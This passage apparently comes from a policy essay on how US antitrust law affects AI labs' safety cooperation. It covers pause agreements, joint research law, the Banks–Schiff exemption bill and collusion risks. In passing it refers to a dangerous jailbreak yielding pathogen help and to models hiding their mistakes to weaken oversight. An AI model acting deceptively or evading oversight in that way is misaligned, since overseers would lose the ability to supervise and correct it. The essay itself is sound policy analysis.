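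A pause works better if companies make firm commitments, notify one another and check that nobody is cheating, but these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The companies could argue that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, or in an industry that can't work without some cooperation, such as professional sports. But a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on an untested argument when losing could cost so much.

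OpenAI's assist clause has the same problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Once the two companies worked out terms, they would have an agreement under which OpenAI stopped developing a product.

| Act | Is there an agreement? | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | No | Outside Section 1 | Arranging with rivals what to publish or withhold |
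| Exchanging threat information | Usually | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Adding prices, release dates or customer data |
| Joint safety research | Yes | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Giving up separate research |
| Agreeing to slow development | Yes | Possibly illegal per se | Firm commitments with no legal requirement behind them |

### The argument that uncertainty deters cooperation

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, set out the fullest version of this argument in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and returned to it in a March 2026 article. He thinks joint testing, incident reports and shared research would probably survive an antitrust challenge. But he argues that a company can't be sure of this, and that an investigation costs money and harms the company's reputation even if it eventually wins. The company may therefore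 decide not to cooperate at all.

A company's lawyers have good reason to be cautious, because they would get the blame if a meeting they approved led to a lawsuit, but no credit if it prevented an accident. Busy researchers may not bother to ask for permission that takes weeks.

The evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation on safety is suggestive. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are lawful. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, and suggests that they may have feared scrutiny if they went further. The best evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed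 how to counter it. Since all of them wanted to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, a lack of commercial motive can't easily explain their caution.

However, much of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed. Members of the Law Reform Institute wrote the Just Security article, and they disclose that they helped shape the Banks–Schiff bill. They also concede that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, and the Forum's six members signed an information-sharing agreement under existing law. Antitrust law therefore probably deters some cooperation, but companies may also use it as an excuse. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy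 group Encode AI, who supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it worried that antitrust law was discouraging joint research, and later extended it to joint production and standard-setting. Joint ventures and standards development organisations may notify the Justice Department and the FTC under the Act. It defines joint ventures broadly, to include theoretical analysis, experiments, testing prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information.

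The law gives such a venture three protections. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason rather than condemn it outright. If it has notified the agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, not three times as much. If the venture wins, it may be able to recover its legal fees. In the earlier example, the companies' exposure would fall from $360 million to $120 million if the law covered their conduct.

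The law on joint research wouldn't cover an agreement between developers to pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. It also excludes dividing up a market, and exchanging information about costs, sales, profits or prices unless the research reasonably requires it. Felstead proposes amending the law to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review.

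Two developers could probably rely on existing law to work together on the test in Case B. The law suits Case A less well because its rule-of-reason protection applies to companies that make or carry out a contract, and an engineer who finds a dangerous jailbreak can't wait for lawyers to draft one. A standing agreement like the Forum's could help, but only for its members.

The law's provisions on standard-setting protect a standards body itself, not the companies that take part in it. They also require open and balanced procedures, so the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed in September might not qualify if those three large companies ran it.

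### Guidance, review letters and cybersecurity law

The Justice Department and the FTC could tell companies how they intend to apply the law. They issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies would normally presume that a collaboration was lawful. One covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it.

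Felstead doubts that these limits would have helped frontier developers, since there are so few such developers. That is clearly right for a project that includes every leading company, but a project between two of them might have qualified under the research test if at least three others were doing comparable work.

The agencies have since held a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several groups have asked them to address AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the old ones, so he may be sympathetic. But guidance wouldn't bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, and a later administration could change it.

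A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Even a favourable letter only describes the department's present intentions. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. Reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but not for a planned research programme.

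The 2015 cybersecurity law gives firmer protection. It exempts companies from antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange information about cyber threats or help one another with defence. Felstead thinks the law might already cover some research that AI developers share, but not clearly enough for them to rely on it. In Case A, a company could argue that the jailbreak is an attack on a computer system. A plaintiff could reply that the danger is a pathogen, which has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

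The law also lapsed in autumn 2025. In February 2026 Congress extended it only to the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A House draft would extend it through fiscal 2035, but political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long renewal, according to an article carried by ArcaMax. A company that builds a permanent exchange around this exemption risks losing its protection whenever Congress misses a renewal deadline.

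### A government order to share

A sharing duty would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that gave its rivals a method under a federal requirement would be obeying the law rather than making a deal. This protection would cover only what the law required. If two companies were required to exchange a training method and their executives also discussed prices, the price discussion would not be protected.

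Informal encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't defend price-fixing by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. President Trump's accord with six AI companies is voluntary, so signing it probably gives them no immunity for what they agree to at the meetings it calls for. A state law would give weaker protection than a federal one, because federal courts shield anticompetitive conduct by private companies only if the state clearly intends it and actively supervises it.

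Under the Defense Production Act, the president can consult companies and arrange voluntary agreements that help national defence, and companies that take part gain a legal defence against antitrust claims. No company would have to share anything, but the government would decide what the agreement covered.

Requiring developers to share safety breakthroughs removes the antitrust problem, but a developer ordered to share a trade secret may be entitled to compensation.

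### The Banks–Schiff exemption

In 2025 the Law Reform Institute began drafting an antitrust exemption for AI modelled on the cybersecurity law. Representative Bob Latta submitted a version to the House as an amendment in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). On 13 July 2026 Senators Schiff and Banks filed their own version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to that day's Congressional Record, it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate could vote on it later but had not adopted it.

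Ten days later the two senators introduced it as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Its two main parts let companies exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks, and agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks.

The bill's sharing provision is broader than "threat information" suggests, because "assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff. The risks it covers include help with biological weapons, theft by China and certain other countries, and deceptive behaviour that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee a model. The bill would therefore cover the jailbreak in Case A, and probably the test in Case B if hiding mistakes makes a model much harder to supervise.

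A company would have to act in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, meaning that no more than an "insubstantial" part of its action could serve any other aim. The recipient would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. Both conditions are serious obstacles for the dual-use method in Case C.

The bill's part on delay requires companies to give the Justice Department written notice before they act, but they don't need its approval. The notice would not be made public. The July amendment to the defence bill covered exchanging information to coordinate a delay, while the later bill expressly covers the agreement to delay. The clause prohibiting price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts applies only to the part on sharing, although Banks's office says that the bill explicitly prohibits them. A delay would still have to be solely for security.

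Both parts work as an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove that it had met the conditions. This makes the exemption harder to abuse, but also less reassuring to companies. If Felstead is right that they fear being sued as much as losing, the defence removes only part of the deterrent. The Justice Department could also seek an injunction if it showed that the cooperation was likely to increase the risks overall.

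The sponsors presented the bill mainly as protection against Chinese espionage. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, says legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on threat assessments, testing and safeguards. Google supported the bill, along with groups as different as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

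The separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. But the exemption didn't settle the matter, because Amodei was asking for legal relief that same September.

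### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press reported that he had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and that Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one.

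The two chief executives may both have been right, because legal risk varies widely across types of safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models without a waiver. But courts might condemn outright an agreement to limit the speed of development, so Amodei had good reason to want legal protection for it.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. According to the Associated Press, the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public support is weak evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs bringing such a claim need more than similar behaviour by competitors, and antitrust law generally doesn't punish companies for asking the government to change the rules. The subscribers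 would have a much stronger case if they found evidence of a private agreement about what to delay and for how long.

Even a weak lawsuit supports Felstead's account of the deterrent. A general counsel who had warned executives that a speech about slowing down might lead to litigation would have been right within days. Guidance from federal agencies wouldn't have prevented the suit, since private plaintiffs don't need the agencies' permission to sue.

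The administration was unsympathetic to the companies' request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" here means that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves by shutting out competitors. The administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it seems to have objected more to an agreement on pace than to the exchange of threat information.

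*AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in November, presents the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One thought review letters would suit the issue well, and another urged the agencies to answer quickly. One expert objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because companies could then ask them to consider any number of other social goals. Another preferred that the government regulate AI directly. At least one would accept an exemption, for fear of a "slippery slope".

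The Chamber had asked about competing companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts' answers are therefore poor evidence of what they would say about an exemption that covered only jailbreak warnings or safety tests. The answers do suggest that this narrower exemption could be harder to pass if it is combined with an exemption for slowing down, as it is in the Banks–Schiff bill.

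### Collusion and smaller companies

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They accept some safety talks and suggest how to organise them until Washington provides better leadership. The fear that companies will use safety as a cover for collusion has a solid historical basis.

The most relevant example is an agreement American carmakers made in the 1950s to share technology for reducing pollution without charging one another royalties. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay pollution controls, since no company needed to fear that a rival would install a better device first. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. An AI company with a guaranteed right to its rivals' safety methods might likewise feel less pressure to develop its own.

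Safety rules can also exclude competitors. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who would vote against approving plastic conduit. Whether or not the plastic was a fire hazard, the steel companies had a commercial reason to call it one. A few large AI developers could similarly agree on tests that cost millions of dollars to run, or call openly released models unsafe because those models compete with their own.

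Supporters of the bill reply that it already contains strong safeguards. Just Security points to the burden of proof, the internal controls, the notice of any delay and the Justice Department's power to seek an injunction. It adds that the exemption would also protect smaller developers, and that they currently have fewer ways to cooperate than Forum members do.

This addresses the fear of open price-fixing better than the fear of exclusion. A start-up would gain the right to cooperate, but the large companies wouldn't have to invite it. If they agreed on a delay, the start-up might never see the notice they filed. Congress could require companies to offer threat warnings to any developer with adequate security, and could publish notices of delay once it was safe to do so. An independent lawyer could attend the meetings and keep a record. Companies could also send safety researchers who have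 no role in pricing or product launches.

### Sharing a safety method

Most of the public dispute in 2026 was about slowing down, and nearly all the rest was about threats. There was very little discussion of whether one company may give another a training method like the one in Case C. Existing law probably allows this. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies could argue that customers would get two coding models that do honest work instead of one. The method's dual-use character makes it a poor fit for the Banks–Schiff exemption but helps in an ordinary antitrust case, because the better product benefits competition.

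To reduce antitrust risk, the companies should avoid promising to adopt the method on the same date or to stop looking for a better one. A fixed fee is also safer than a royalty on each customer. If two companies license methods to each other and each pays the other $5 a month per subscriber, both have a reason to raise their prices. With a written contract, they could also notify the agencies under the 1984 law and limit their liability to actual damages.

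Antitrust law is therefore a substantial obstacle to an agreement on the pace of development, a smaller and more fixable obstacle to sharing urgent warnings, and probably not the main reason that companies keep training methods to themselves. Even with an antitrust exemption, the inventor in Case C would still expect to lose customers by sharing.
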